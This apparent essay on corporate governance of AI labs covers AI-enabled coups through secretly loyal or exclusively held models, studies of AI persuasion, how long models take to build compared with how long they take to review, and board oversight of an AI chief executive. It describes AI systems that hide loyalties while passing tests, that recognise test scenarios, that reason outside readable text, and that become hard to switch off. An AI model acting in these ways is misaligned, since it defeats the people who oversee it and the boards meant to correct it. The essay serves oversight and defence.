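The threat of a walkout may grow before it shrinks. Anthropic told METR that AI was speeding up its research mainly by assisting people and less by working alone. While that lasts, a lab may depend on a few dozen researchers who know how to direct AI agents. Each would be harder to replace than one of the 750 people who signed OpenAI's letter, and a few dozen people can agree to leave together more easily than several hundred can.

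### Exclusive access

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider an extreme version of this problem in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, and those others could refuse. Davidson and his colleagues argue that sufficiently advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power without that cooperation.

They describe three ways this could happen. Leaders could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems loyal only to those leaders. The head of an AI project could build systems that pass every test but are secretly loyal to that person. Or a few senior people could keep exclusive access to AI with superhuman skill in areas such as strategy, persuasion and hacking, and use it to gain more power.

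They recommend that AI projects set and enforce rules against misuse, check their systems for secret loyalties, and share the most capable systems with several parties so that a few leaders don't have them to themselves. They also want governments to oversee these projects more closely.

A lab's board could adopt ordinary access rules for powerful models. Nobody, including the chief executive, could use a powerful model without its usual safeguards unless a second person approved. The company would keep a record of such use that the executive couldn't edit, and send it to the board's safety committee. The committee's own staff would get access to any model the executive's office uses.

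A board could want these rules even if it thinks a coup is unlikely, because they would also make it harder for an executive to use an unreleased model to search staff messages for critics or plan a campaign against a director. Sharing access increases the risk of theft and misuse, so the lab should share it with only a few people who answer to different bodies. At SpaceX or Meta, where the chief executive controls the board, an outside authority would probably have to enforce the rules.

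### Can AI argue directors into a decision?

An executive's staff can also use AI to write the board's papers. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments involving 6,923 people.

In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then discussed it by text, typically for about 14 minutes, with an AI system or a person who tried to change their mind, and rated it again. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion, compared with a chat about a neutral subject, and how much further AI moved it.

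| Human persuaders | Points they moved opinion | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the topics and were paid for about eight hours of research. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for professional canvassers.

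AI's lead seems to come from volume. The AI wrote 294 words per reply, while the debaters wrote 54. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation closely predicted how persuasive the conversation was. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants mostly couldn't tell them apart.

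These effect sizes don't carry over to board papers. A paper can't reply to a reader's doubts, and the experiment's participants were online volunteers talking to a stranger. Directors know the executive, have a legal duty of care and can discuss the paper with one another. AI may also help staff write a clearer and more accurate paper than they would have produced in a hurry. The experiment would be a closer match if directors questioned the lab's own chatbot before a meeting.

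The finding about volume is still a good reason to limit the length of board papers. A board could also ask for a numbered list of each paper's main factual claims, with the file that supports each one. Checking 40 claims at 15 minutes each would take an analyst ten hours, which is reasonable before a major release. Telling directors that AI drafted the paper would probably help less, because Hackenburg and colleagues report that labelling messages as AI-generated has not been found to make them less persuasive.

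When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That does little to protect directors who vote the same afternoon on a release they can't reverse. Waiting a few weeks before the vote might help, but the researchers didn't measure opinion that soon.

### Time to build and time to check

By the time a board has checked a paper, the lab may have moved on. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that labs publish two numbers for each new generation of models. One is the time from the start of training until the model is ready for release. The other is the time an independent team with full access takes to complete a review whose scope it fixed in advance.

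They worry about what they call review debt, which grows when a lab trains or releases its next model before anyone has properly assessed important questions about the last one. They therefore propose that each lab also state in advance what it must finish before taking the next step. They don't claim that checking must take less time than building.

In this invented example, a lab starts each model as soon as it finishes the previous one. One review team needs 60 days per model, and the board meets every 90 days. The table covers a 360-day year.

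| Days to build a model | Models finished | Reviews finished | Models not fully reviewed at year's end | Models finished between board meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 or 1 |
| 60 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 1 or 2 |
| 30 | 12 | 5 | 7 | 3 |

Cutting the time to build a model from 120 days to 60 does little harm, but cutting it to 30 creates a backlog of reviews. A second review team would clear most of the backlog, but each review would still arrive 60 days after its model was ready, and by then the lab would have finished two more models.

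The lab could remove this delay by waiting for each review before starting the next model. It would then finish a model every 90 days instead of every 30, a serious disadvantage if its competitors don't wait. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge this problem and think a lab can publish the two numbers on its own, but that a binding rule should be in a contract that also covers its competitors.

AI could speed up the reviews as well, though people would then have to decide how far to trust the AI reviewers. Labs could also manipulate both numbers by starting the first clock late or declaring a review complete too early, so Rosenbacke and colleagues want an independent supervisor to keep the clocks. They also warn that how long a review takes doesn't show how good it is, so the numbers don't measure safety. But a director with no technical training can still see from them when building is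 getting faster and checking isn't.

The board's calendar adds to the delay. A problem that arises on a random day waits an average of 45 days for a quarterly meeting. In the example, that is over a third of the time needed to build a model at the slowest pace, and one and a half times the time needed at the fastest. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports Anthropic's remark that even self-improving AI couldn't bring forward an election fixed by a constitution. Directors, however, set most of their own timetable. They could give two or three members the power to meet within 48 hours and pause a training run until the full board can discuss it.

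### AI on the directors' side

AI might help directors more than executives, because a chief executive already has hundreds of specialists to summarise evidence and find holes in an argument, while a part-time director may have none. An AI assistant could compare a new safety report with the last five, list any tests that have been dropped, and explain technical terms at any hour without the embarrassment of asking a colleague. It also has no career that the executive could damage in retaliation, unlike an employee who helps the board.

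The experiments give only indirect evidence about how much an AI assistant would improve a real board's decisions. The debate experiments suggest that people judge better after hearing AI argue both sides, and that hearing only one side doesn't help. Coaching seems to help less. The elite debaters in Hackenburg and colleagues' study spent eight hours with a tool that showed them what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards they made about 50% more checkable claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could have been chance. Directors also have a different task from these debaters, because they need to judge arguments rather than win them.

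An assistant can analyse only the files it receives. If the safety team's request for three more weeks isn't among them, the assistant will produce a fluent summary without it, and the directors may feel better informed than they are. A board that buys an assistant therefore still needs internal auditors or other people who can find the missing files.

It also matters who supplies the assistant. The obvious choice at a lab is the lab's own model, set up by employees who report to the chief executive. They could choose which documents it searches, write its standing instructions and perhaps read the directors' questions. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that companies that build persuasive AI could influence disputes by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Even if nobody interferes, a director who asks a model whether a closely related model is safe is relying on one that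 may have the same faults.

A competitor's model would avoid some of these problems, but the board would have to send the company's secrets to that competitor. The board might do better to use a model with published weights, running on computers that its staff control. This model would probably be weaker than the lab's best system, so the directors could use both and look closely at the points where the two models disagree. They could also test each model by having an auditor plant a few errors in old board papers and counting how many the model finds.

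### An AI chief executive

In a 2025 interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, Sam Altman said it would reflect badly on him if OpenAI weren't the first big company with an AI chief executive. Business Today reported that in November 2026, he and Greg Brockman strongly disagreed with gradually handing control to AI. The two positions are compatible if people keep a real power to overrule and replace the system. Delaware law requires every director to be a natural person, so an AI chief executive of a Delaware corporation would still have a human board above it.

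The capability gap between an AI chief executive and its directors could be wider than any between two people. Before appointing the system, the board could run it through simulated crises, though it might recognise them as tests. After the appointment, the board could keep a record of every instruction the system gave. Brockman warned that reading a model's written reasoning may become less useful as models do more of their computation without writing it down.

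A human chief executive who lies to the board risks losing their salary and reputation, and sometimes going to prison. Penalties like these would do little to deter an AI chief executive, so the directors would have to rely on the system's training, on limits to what it could do without approval, and on their ability to switch it off.

A company that had organised all its work around one AI system might be unable to function without it. That could make the system hard to switch off, even though it would lack the support among investors that Altman had when he was dismissed in 2023. The board would need to keep managers who could take over from the system, and have them practise doing so.

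The people who train and update the system could also hold much of the real authority. If Altman gave his job to an OpenAI model and kept a say in its training, he could leave the post without losing his influence over the company. The directors would need to have the model checked for hidden loyalties by specialists whom neither he nor the model had chosen, and to control who could change it after they appointed it.
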